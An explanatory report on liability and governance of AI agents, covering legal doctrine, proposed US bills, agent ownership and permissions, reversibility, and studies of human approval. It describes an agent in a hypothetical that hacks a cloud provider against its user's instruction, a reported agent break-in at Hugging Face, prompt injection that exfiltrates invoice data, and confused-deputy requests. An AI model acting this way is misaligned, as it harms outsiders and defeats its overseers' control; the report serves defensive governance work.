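The group tested both kinds of liability on a hypothetical case. Company Y sells a personal assistant agent that can operate a computer. Its terms forbid illegal uses and state that users remain responsible for the agent, which may sometimes act unexpectedly. Alice gives the agent access to a document, stored by cloud provider Z, that contains her contact and credit card details. With each task, she tells the agent to ask permission before any sensitive or high-impact step.

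Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, which causes further downtime and exposes other people's files. Some of those people become victims of identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had classified the hack as high-impact and noted that it would normally consult Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

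Z and the other victims would first have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. Company Y may have been best placed to prevent the hack, but a duty to everyone whom its agent might affect would be close to a duty to the whole world. On the other hand, firms sell agents for use on a large scale, and their customers expect them to fix security flaws, so some duty to outsiders is arguable. If there is one, the claimants must then find somebody who breached it:

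| Party | What reasonable care might require | Difficulty for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclose its limitations | The developer does not control how others use the model |
| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites that are known to be harmful | The browser tool worked as intended |
| Company Y | Test the agent for unsafe acts, add safeguards and let users supervise it | Y had warned that the agent might act unexpectedly |
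| Alice | Require confirmation of risky steps and monitor the agent | She did require it, and constant monitoring would be a heavy burden |

A court could also reduce Z's damages if Z had been careless, but in the hypothetical its security measures met the industry standard.

The agent's written reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would not have helped, since the agent disregarded the one she gave it. But IMDA cautions that such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision, so a court should hesitate to rely on it. Hacking a server is an extreme escalation from booking a class, so a court might find the losses too remote. The group recognised that everyone involved may have taken reasonable care. If so, the victims would receive nothing for negligence.

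Under strict liability, victims would probably be paid. In the version the group considered, a defined set of firms, such as the model developer, system provider and deployer, would share liability, and a victim could claim against any of them. The firms would then argue over how much each should contribute. One firm might have to pay first because it had the most money or was closest to the harm.

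Supporters of strict liability liked that victims would not have to trace a fault through several companies' systems. Opponents worried that firms would face open-ended claims, since harm from agents can spread widely and unpredictably, and that users would be less careful if somebody else always paid. They also objected that careful and careless firms would be treated alike. This objection seems weaker than the others, because careful firms should have fewer accidents to pay for and a court could consider their conduct when dividing the damages. The worry about open-ended claims is more serious, and the group discussed capping damages or limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or sales to consumers. It also discussed keeping liability based on fault but making the defendant disprove some points.

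The group did not choose between these options. Most members thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though claimants would face serious practical difficulties. Its members included academics, practising lawyers and staff from OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the paper does not present their views as those of their employers.

### Hacking that nobody intended

If Alice had broken into Z's servers herself, she could have faced prosecution. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. When an agent does the hacking, it is hard to say who had the necessary intention.

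Alice asked only for a place in a class, and Company Y had forbidden illegal uses. If the agent is treated as their tool, its act might count as theirs, but a tool has no intention to attribute to them. Courts can attribute an employee's knowledge to a company, but only if an employee knew about the hack. A prosecutor might argue that a company intended a break-in if it knew that its agents often hacked systems to finish tasks and kept running them anyway. That conduct looks more like recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk), which a law that requires intention may not cover.

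Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that current law makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for hacking without human intent (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Courts may soon have to consider this problem. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general has also sued, but under consumer protection law, which may let the state avoid the question of who intended to hack.

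On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to amend the CFAA. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would also cover operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group.

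If liability depends on the agent being reckless, courts will face the same problem as before, because recklessness is also a state of mind. By Hawley's own description, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way". This is clearer, since a court can examine what a person knew when they gave an agent its access.

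The condition for developers may exclude few of them. Many current models can do some hacking, and their developers usually know it, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The Singapore group could not answer that question for negligence, and it is more troubling when the penalty could be prison. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel in October where experts warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

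The bill was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright wrote about it on 9 November 2026, and no federal statute covered liability for AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Hawley and Murphy's bill concerns hacking, so it would not apply to the company's misdirected $4,000.

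### Two academic proposals

Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, think that courts can deal with intention without deciding whether machines have minds. Courts already infer a person's intention from conduct and attribute intentions to corporations. In a white paper that Jones Walker summarises on Mondaq, Gervais and Nay suggest five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

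- *Autonomy and initiative:* how far the agent's act differed from what a human had directed.
- *Goal persistence:* whether the agent kept pursuing its objective despite obstacles.
- *Inducement of reliance:* whether its designers meant it to gain users' trust or emotional engagement.
- *Opacity:* whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour.
- *Deployment context:* whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

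Alice's agent would score high on initiative because nobody directed it to hack anything, and high on persistence because it treated Z's maintenance as an obstacle to overcome. The payments agent that accepted a forged invoice would score lower on both, which fits the intuition that it made a mistake while Alice's agent broke in.

But the five factors are not an established legal test, and it is unclear how a court should weigh them. They also seem better at showing that an act was intentional than at showing whose intention it was. In the hacking case, the agent's intention could still be attributed to the model developer, Company Y or Alice. Attributing it to one of them might be reasonable for deciding who pays compensation, but it would be a poor basis for imprisoning someone for an act they knew nothing about.

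Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, take medieval English animal law as their model. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they would classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
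| Lower risk | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of people have modified |
| Higher risk | "Pit bull", such as a system that prioritises emergency patients | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Under Weinstock's proposal, owners of "Pomeranian" and "pit bull" agents would be liable for the harm their agents do, and pit bulls would need closer regulation. The law would largely tolerate "foxes", though malicious or extremely careless creators could still be liable. Regulators would keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. He suggests that if nobody can trace an agent to a human, the agent itself should be liable, as a corporation is, with insurance pools or public funds to help pay its victims.

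In the proposal's terms, the payments agent would be something like a pit bull, because it has a known owner, for whom it handles $40 million a month. For such agents, the proposal mostly confirms that the owner should pay. It is more ambitious about wolves, the agents with no owner, but losing control of an agent does not make it ownerless. *Harvard Magazine* compares the Hugging Face attack to the wolf scenario, yet OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. Dog tags that identify an agent's owner would help with honest mistakes, but a criminal could presumably remove them.

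The comparison with corporations is also doubtful. A corporation usually has assets and directors, whereas a stray agent may have neither, and limited liability could protect whoever released it. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI as "a blunt instrument", arguing that existing rules of attribution can serve the same purpose. Insurance could compensate victims without legal personhood, although members of the October panel doubted whether insurers could price the risk. The technology changes quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, so a single flaw could produce many claims at once.

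### Where supplier contracts put the loss

While legislators discuss making developers pay, some suppliers have used their contracts to pass responsibility to business customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that from 30 October 2026, Meta's terms make these customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features. Businesses accept the terms by continuing to use Meta's products, with no negotiation. Separate terms also require a customer to cover Meta's legal costs if, for example, the customer's agent misstates a refund policy and someone sues Meta. Those terms exclude Meta's liability for lost profits and several other kinds of loss as far as the law allows.

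AB 316 may not help such a customer much. It would stop Meta from defending a claim by pointing to its model's autonomy, but Meta could rely on the contract instead, and the statute preserves other defences. Some jurisdictions, including Singapore, limit unfair disclaimers. In the US, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a more direct restriction. His draft bill, described in FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, would give providers of certain agents duties to their users, similar to those of a trustee, that no contract could waive. Warner introduced a bill based on the draft in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

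The company in the running example would probably struggle to recover its $4,000 under an ordinary software contract, even one without a broad disclaimer. UK law implies a term that a supplier will use reasonable care and skill, but Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that this does not guarantee accurate results. A supplier that had tested its agent properly could meet the standard even if the agent then sent money to a fraudster. Suppliers also often replace the implied term with one based on good industry practice, but few accepted standards for agents exist yet.

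It may be reasonable to hold customers responsible for software that only makes suggestions, since they decide whether to act on them. This is harder to justify when the supplier designs an agent to act and the customer has little control over how it works. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* recommends borrowing terms from outsourcing contracts, in which a provider performs a service with its own staff. Such a contract would state which actions the provider's agents may and may not take, and when they must stop for human approval. For the payments agent, it might allow transfers to accounts already on file but require a clerk's approval before any change of bank details. The company would have to agree on those limits internally before negotiating them with a supplier.

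## Naming an owner and limiting authority before deployment

Before the company can write limits into a supplier's contract, it has to list its agents, name who answers for each, and decide what each may do. It makes sense to work in that order, because nobody can answer for an agent the company does not know about, and it is hard to limit an agent that logs in with somebody else's password.

### Listing every agent

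Many organisations do not have a complete list of their agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reported in April that 82% of enterprises in its survey had agents they had not known about. Strata (2026), which sells identity software and so benefits from alarming numbers, puts the share of organisations with a real-time inventory at 21%. Still, a company could easily lose count. Reid and colleagues point out that software suppliers now build agents into everyday office tools, so employees can acquire one without anyone having decided to deploy it. Employees may also connect an agent to their own mailbox to save time.

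IMDA calls this uncontrolled growth "agent sprawl" and recommends that one central system issue every agent's identity and track its permissions. This lets the company see which agents it has and remove those it no longer needs. But it won't catch an agent that uses an employee's login. The company would also have to look for accounts that nobody claims, or for signs of automated use, such as a clerk's account editing 200 records a minute at three in the morning.

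Agents inside purchased software need an entry too. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, restricts these agents by default to the supplier's own product, so they cannot act across MSD's other systems.

### One person who answers

The company should choose an owner for each agent on the list before anything goes wrong, because afterwards the problem of many hands may make it impossible to find one person or agent that caused the harm. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest attaching accountability to roles fixed in advance, such as the system's owner or whoever approves its use. The payments manager would then have to explain a wrong transfer even if nobody could establish which step had failed. If the company records her post as well as her name, her successor takes over the agent when she leaves.

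Under IMDA's looser rule, an agent's identity should lead to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. A department is a poor choice because each member can wait for another to reply to the finance director. A supervising agent cannot be held accountable, so its own entry would have to lead to a person.

There is little independent data on how many organisations name owners. The Executive Brief's *42% of leaders hide AI use, yet 85% say each agent has an owner* reports figures from the software vendor Ivanti, in which 85% of IT professionals believed every agent had a named owner but only 42% said ownership was clear. If these figures are right, many owners are probably named only as a formality.

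The Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, 18% said business or product owners, and 15% were unsure. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) notes that a vendor, Aembit, commissioned this survey too. The spread between departments is not necessarily a problem, because engineers may be the right owners for a coding agent. But an owner in IT might not recognise an unusual payment by the payments agent.

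Uncertainty about who decides extends beyond agents to AI in general. In a survey by Pearl Meyer, an executive pay consultancy, only 34% of top executives said it was consistently clear who made decisions about AI, compared with 57% of the senior managers and professionals below them (Fortune, 2026).

An owner also needs enough authority to do the job. In a study by IBM (2026), two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said that they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This figure is hard to interpret because IBM sells products for controlling AI and few executives fully control anything. A more useful test is whether the owner can stop the agent. Reid and colleagues say that human reviewers need authority to stop an agent, pause its workflow, revoke its tools, roll back actions that have not yet taken effect and switch to manual working. If the payments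 manager has to ask IT on Friday evening to stop the agent and wait until Monday, she does not have the authority an owner needs.

### Dividing the duties

The owner cannot do all the work herself. IMDA illustrates how an organisation might divide it among four groups:

| Group | Duties in IMDA's framework | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and a process for escalating problems | The finance director decides which payments the agent may make and whether $8,000 a month in expected losses is tolerable |
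| Product team | Design, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Engineers build in the payment limits and watch for errors |
| Cybersecurity team | Set baseline safeguards, study likely threats and attack the system to find weaknesses | Security staff send forged invoices to see what gets through |
| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training and report problems promptly | Clerks check changed bank details and report odd payments |

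None of these groups is the single owner of a particular agent. In a case study that IMDA includes, PwC Singapore, the professional services firm, assigns one to a system of three agents that draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. This "use case owner" confirms that the system serves a legitimate business need, remains accountable for its responsible use, and ensures that people oversee it properly. A technology risk team advises on controls, access rights and data sources. The firm's AI Factory, which built the system, maintains its prompts, tools and guardrails, and handles changes to the underlying model so that users don't have to. The users, who know the subject, check and approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

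This division makes it fairly clear whom to ask about a given problem. If a model update made the drafts worse, the AI Factory would have to explain why it had let the update through. But the case study gives no results, and drafting a report is easier to oversee than paying a supplier, because a specialist reads every draft and can correct it before anyone uses it. Nobody checks 10,000 transfers a month that carefully, so the payments manager has to rely more on limits that take effect before the money leaves.

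### An identity and a grant of authority

An agent needs its own identity so that the company can tell its actions from everyone else's. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 36% of organisations gave agents a dedicated identity, 43% used shared or generic accounts, and 31% let agents use a person's identity. Many organisations did more than one of these. Suppose the payments agent shares an account with two older programs and a clerk. The bank's records would show which account sent the $4,000, but the company might not know which of the four had used it. The company also could not block the agent's access to the account without blocking the clerk's.

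IMDA recommends that each identity be unique and cryptographically verifiable by other systems. It also recommends recording the capacity in which the agent acted. The payments agent might pay an invoice on its nightly run under the payments manager's standing authority, or it might pay one because a clerk asked for an urgent payment. The transfer would look the same either way, but a different person would have to explain it in each case.

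The company must then decide what the agent may do. IMDA's general principle is least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. As a rule of thumb, it adds that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, and that the organisation should clearly record what they delegated. If the payments manager can approve transfers of up to $25,000, she cannot authorise the agent to send $30,000.

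This rule is sensible, but it does not limit how often the agent acts. The manager might send twenty transfers of $25,000 in a busy day, for a total of $500,000. An agent with the same permission could send 500 in an hour, for a total of $12.5 million. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) makes the similar point that every step in a series can be permitted and the steps can still produce a result that nobody approved. The agent therefore also needs a limit on its total payments.

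Another problem arises when several people authorise the same agent. Companies often let one employee change bank details and another send money, so that neither can redirect a payment alone. If both gave the agent their permissions, neither would have exceeded their own authority, but the agent could redirect a payment alone. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not easily handle agents that act for several people with different permissions. A simple solution in this case is to let the agent draft a change of bank details but require a clerk to confirm it from her own account.

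### Expiry and revocation

Permissions tend to outlast their purpose unless someone has to renew them. SecurityBrief US reports a survey in which 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities. IMDA recommends limiting authorisations to a set time or session. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a stricter approach, "just-in-time" access, in which the agent receives a permission for one task and loses it when the task ends. The payments agent could receive permission to send money when a batch of invoices is ready and lose it when the batch is finished. A thief who stole its credentials between batches could not use them to pay anyone.

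Someone may also need to reduce or withdraw an agent's authority while it is working. Reid and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates for server hardware in an online marketplace. Its user authorises it to spend $20,000, realises a few days later that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process. The agent should have checked its authority again immediately before committing.

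Before the payments agent goes live, its entry in the company's list might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The payments manager, with a named deputy |
| Identity | "payments-agent", which no person or other program uses |
| Authority | Granted by the payments manager, within limits set by the finance director |
| May | Read invoices, draft changes to supplier records, and pay accounts already on file |
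| May not | Confirm a change of bank details, add a supplier, or give another agent the power to pay |
| Limits | $25,000 per transfer and $2.5 million per day |
| Can stop it | The payments manager, her deputy and the engineer on duty, without further approval |
| Expires | After 90 days, or when the payments manager leaves her post |

The agent pays about $2 million on an average working day, so the daily limit leaves some room for busy days, but losing the full amount would still be a large loss. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and partner agencies in four other countries recommend introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Paying suppliers is not low-risk, so the company might start with invoices under $1,000 and raise the limits at each renewal if the agent does well.

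### When agents create other agents

Suppose that at month's end the payments agent creates 50 sub-agents to compare invoices with delivery records. If one of them makes a mistake, the company needs to trace it back to the payments manager. For this to work, each sub-agent needs several things from the agent that created it:

- *An identity of its own*, since the 50 sub-agents may be identical copies and the records must show which one acted.
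- *A link to its origin*, naming the agent that created it, the task, and the person whose authority it ultimately uses.
- *Narrower permissions*, covering only its part of the task. A sub-agent that compares documents does not need to send money.
- *An end*, meaning a time limit and a way to receive the order to stop.

IMDA advises that authorisations should generally not be transferable. A sub-agent should therefore receive a new, narrower authorisation, not a copy of its parent's credentials. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that agents often pass credentials along chains whose links nobody has verified, and they regard each handover as a potential gap in accountability.

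A sub-agent can get around narrow permissions by persuading a more powerful agent to act for it. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. For example, a sub-agent might read a forged invoice and ask the payments agent to pay it urgently. The payments agent has permission to pay, and language models tend to treat such requests as legitimate, so it may comply. Every identity in the records would be correct, but nobody with authority would have asked for the payment. Reid and colleagues recommend checking at each sensitive action that the request has authority behind it, as well as that the agent carrying it out has permission.

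Stopping the parent may also leave its sub-agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down to every sub-agent, and that sub-agents have time limits and a cap on their number in case the shutdown fails. IMDA notes that today's authentication systems usually assume a single individual and have difficulty when agents create other agents. Until these systems improve, it seems wise not to let sub-agents make any payments.

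### Where the company's reach ends

All these steps assume that the company can decide how the agents work. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers by the rules the interacting agents share.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. The payments agent and its sub-agents fall into this category, even if a vendor runs the underlying model, because the company can assign every agent's identity and shut them all down.

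In *federated governance*, agents from several organisations interact under agreed rules, as in the marketplace where the purchasing agent bought its servers. The company still governs its own agent, but it cannot inspect the seller's agent or reverse a deal by itself. It depends on the marketplace for other protections, such as a shared identity system that links each agent to a verified owner, or a cooling-off period before deals become final.

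In *open environments*, no central body sets rules for everyone. Agents can adopt common identity standards voluntarily, but nobody can require them to. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A company whose agent interacts with unfamiliar agents like these should assume it cannot trust them and restrict what its own agent can do.

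A company can leave the first tier without noticing. The payments agent might email a supplier to query a change of bank details, in a message meant for a person. If an agent now handles the supplier's inbox, the company is dealing with an agent it does not govern, perhaps under no agreed rules. The reply could also come from a fraudster's agent. The payments manager cannot find out who owns the agent that replied, but she can require a clerk to phone the supplier, using the number already on file, before confirming the change.

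## Setting controls by whether an action can be undone

The clerk phones the supplier before confirming new bank details because the company cannot get its money back afterwards. Most mistakes need less care because they can be corrected later. If the payments agent misspells a supplier's address, for example, someone can easily fix it the following week. But once a transfer has settled in a fraudster's account, a later check can only show what happened, so a control meant to prevent the loss has to act before the money leaves.

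IMDA treats reversibility as one of the factors that determine how much damage an agent's mistake can do. It recommends checkpoints before irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments.

### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time and at acceptable cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, similarly calls an action irreversible when no compensating step exists or the step would cost too much. The company might recover its $4,000 from the fraudster through a two-year lawsuit abroad, but planning on that would be unwise.

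Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse its effects on the outside world, such as a payment it has already sent. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a separate category for these effects. The software can restore the agent's own state, but it "cannot recall what the world already saw".

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

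1. Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever wants to restore it can do so without anybody else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An edited supplier record usually meets all three conditions. A settled transfer fails the second because the company needs the bank or the recipient to cooperate. A leaked file fails the third, even if the company has a backup.

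When the company cannot fully undo an action, it may still be able to compensate for the effects. It can send a correction after a wrong email, although the recipient has read the first one. It can cancel a contract, but it may owe a fee, and the other side may already have bought materials. There is often no real compensation for leaked data, because nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

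Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file undid the agent's edit but also erased changes a colleague had made since. Deleting a database table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but erased a row somebody had later added to the table. Merging the versions worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits. Similarly, if the company restored last night's supplier records to remove one bad edit, it would lose every correct change its clerks had made today.

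People can reasonably disagree about whether an action is reversible. With AI assistance, Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools that agents use, on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes disclosure to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, the draft put 115 in R4. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and he rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the draft had. He had mostly approved ratings that an AI proposed, so his review was not an independent check. Their software treats any call it does not recognise as R4, which seems the right default when even the scale's creators have trouble applying it.

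### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Rating each action separately can miss harm caused by a sequence of actions. If a clerk did not have to confirm new bank details, the payments agent could replace a supplier's account number with a fraudster's, pay that account, and then restore the old number. The money would be gone and the supplier's record would look correct, even though the first and third steps are easy to reverse and the second is an ordinary payment to an account on file.

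Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give a similar example involving data. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file. At this point the user could still fix the problem by deleting the file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the person approving the request has no obvious reason to refuse.

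One remedy is to let earlier steps affect how strictly the system treats later ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule under which an agent that has read any data needs approval to send anything to a destination that is not on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs, which included 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Their rule would have required approval for all 29 of those actions, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have led to 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the simpler rule. The 11 additional attack actions would have required approval only because the rule treated web visits as possible leaks, and a replay cannot show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

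That rule would not have stopped the invoice file, because the auditor was on the approved list. A system would have to check the file's contents to catch it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which sources each file came from and compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when they used it to block actions, unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far each call can be reversed and adds up the loss over a sequence.

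### What an error costs and when approval pays

The company can estimate how much reversibility is worth to it:

Expected monthly loss = N × p × S × (1 − r)

Here N is the number of actions in a month, p is the error rate, S is the loss per error, and r is the share of that loss the company recovers. The payments agent makes 10,000 transfers a month, with one error in a thousand and a loss of $4,000 per error. For the same number of errors, the company expects to lose $40,000 a month if it recovers nothing and $2,000 if it recovers 95%.

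The same quantities can be used to help decide which transfers a person should approve. If the approver catches a share c of the errors, approval saves an average of p × S × (1 − r) × c per transfer. Approval is worth requiring when this saving exceeds k, the cost of one approval.

Suppose an approval costs $2 and a clerk catches 80% of errors. If the money can't be recovered, approval is worth its cost for transfers above $2,500, which includes the average transfer. Requiring approval for all 10,000 transfers would cost $20,000 a month and prevent $32,000 of losses. If the clerk catches only 30% of errors, the same $20,000 prevents $12,000 of losses. The threshold rises to about $6,700, so approval is no longer worth its cost for the average transfer.

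Recovering losses changes the answer even more. If the company recovered 95% of its losses, paying a clerk who caught 80% of errors to approve transfers would be worthwhile only for those above $50,000, twice the agent's limit. Approval is therefore most useful for actions that nobody can undo.

This calculation assumes that large and small transfers are equally likely to be wrong, but a fraudster who learned that nobody checks payments under $2,500 would send invoices for $2,400. The company should therefore also check some smaller payments at random. The calculation also assumes that each approval costs $2, which pays for about four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. At that rate, the company would need four full-time clerks to approve everything. The single clerk described earlier had less than a minute for each transfer, so expecting her to catch 80% of the errors is optimistic.

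### Whether people catch the errors

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, examined nearly a million tool uses by agents. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are self-reported, and Claude did the classifying. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data or tell whether some of the actions were simulated. If 0.8% is right, the sample still included about 8,000 irreversible actions. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can undo many changes, so the 0.8% figure is a poor guide to agents that send money.

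A person asked to approve an action may not be paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate is not alarming in itself. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

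Anthropic published these results while announcing that the classifier would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also weren't working on their own code and may have cared less about it. Still, one would expect automation bias to cause a decline over the session, since each harmless request makes the next seem safer.

Other research suggests that fatigue and poor prompts can weaken user review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness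 and pressure to deliver, and that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent found another way to continue.

People who stop approving each step may still be supervising. In Anthropic's February study, new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruptions may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that edits code, because a user who notices a bad edit can reverse it. It would not work for money transfers, which may settle before anyone interrupts.

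Better prompts seem to help people reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about requests from an agent. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0% of unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a summary of the action's effects, linked to the evidence, approved 24.2%, but their median decision took 33.2 seconds instead of 16.3. Most of the improvement came from the extra information, since a plain log of the same facts brought unsafe approvals down to 32.5%. The study was too small to show that the summary was better than the log.

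Asking people to set rules in advance may not stop AI agents from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions one at a time let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw, and policies that users wrote beforehand blocked an even smaller share than those people did.

If these results applied to the payments agent, and an approval still cost $2, they would imply very different thresholds:

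| Study and condition | Share of bad requests caught | Smallest transfer worth approving |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 76% | $2,600 |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one action at a time | 60% | $3,400 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | $4,400 |
| Anthropic, all testers | 14% | $14,700 |
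| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $40,000 |

The last threshold is above the agent's $25,000 limit, so it would not be worth paying a clerk that tired to approve any of the agent's transfers. The true figure for a finance department could be anywhere in this range. But half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and a clerk who sees one wrong transfer in a thousand will probably be less alert.

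The formula also leaves out the harm of refusing legitimate requests. Volunteers who were given the summary of consequences turned down about 14% of them. A clerk who refused correct payments at the same rate would hold up about 1,400 of them a month to catch seven or eight wrong ones.

To check whether its own approvers are paying attention, a company can track how often they override the agent and how long they take, as IMDA recommends. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, but it is hard to interpret when errors are rare. A clerk who caught every error would reject only 10 of the 10,000 transfers, a rate close to that of a clerk who rejects none. Response times are more useful. Someone who approves a payment in two seconds can't have compared the account number with the invoice, although taking a minute doesn't prove that they did. Neither measure gives the catch rate, so the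 company still needs a trial with planted errors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act also addresses automation bias. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. The safeguards should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. These duties do not apply yet. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants but not paying suppliers.

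Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every action. For some uses of remote biometric identification, however, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The evidence on approval suggests that knowing about automation bias does little to help someone facing their fiftieth prompt. Being able to reverse an output or stop the system also helps little after an irreversible action. If a company relies on a single tired approver for such actions, that person mostly serves as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame when the system fails.

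### Losses too rare to average

Expected loss is a reasonable guide when errors are small and frequent. With about ten wrong transfers a month, the company will lose roughly what the formula predicts and can budget for it. Expected loss works poorly for a rare, large loss, such as a hijacked agent sending a whole month's $40 million to a fraudster.

Suppose the chance of a $40 million loss is one in 10,000 each month. The expected loss is $4,000 a month, a tenth of the $40,000 the company expects to lose from ordinary errors if it recovers nothing. The rarer loss may still deserve more attention, because the company can absorb $40,000 a month for years, whereas a single loss of $40 million might bankrupt it.

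The company also has no good way to know that the chance is one in 10,000. If the agent has run for two years without such a disaster, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a chance of nearly 12% a month, which would make the expected loss about $4.7 million a month. The company should not base its decision about precautions on an estimate that could be a thousand times too low.

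A hard cap limits the loss whatever its probability, so the company doesn't need to estimate that probability. With a cap of $2.5 million a day, the agent cannot lose $40 million in an afternoon. It could still lose $7.5 million if nobody noticed for three days, so the company should set the cap based partly on how quickly it would notice a problem.

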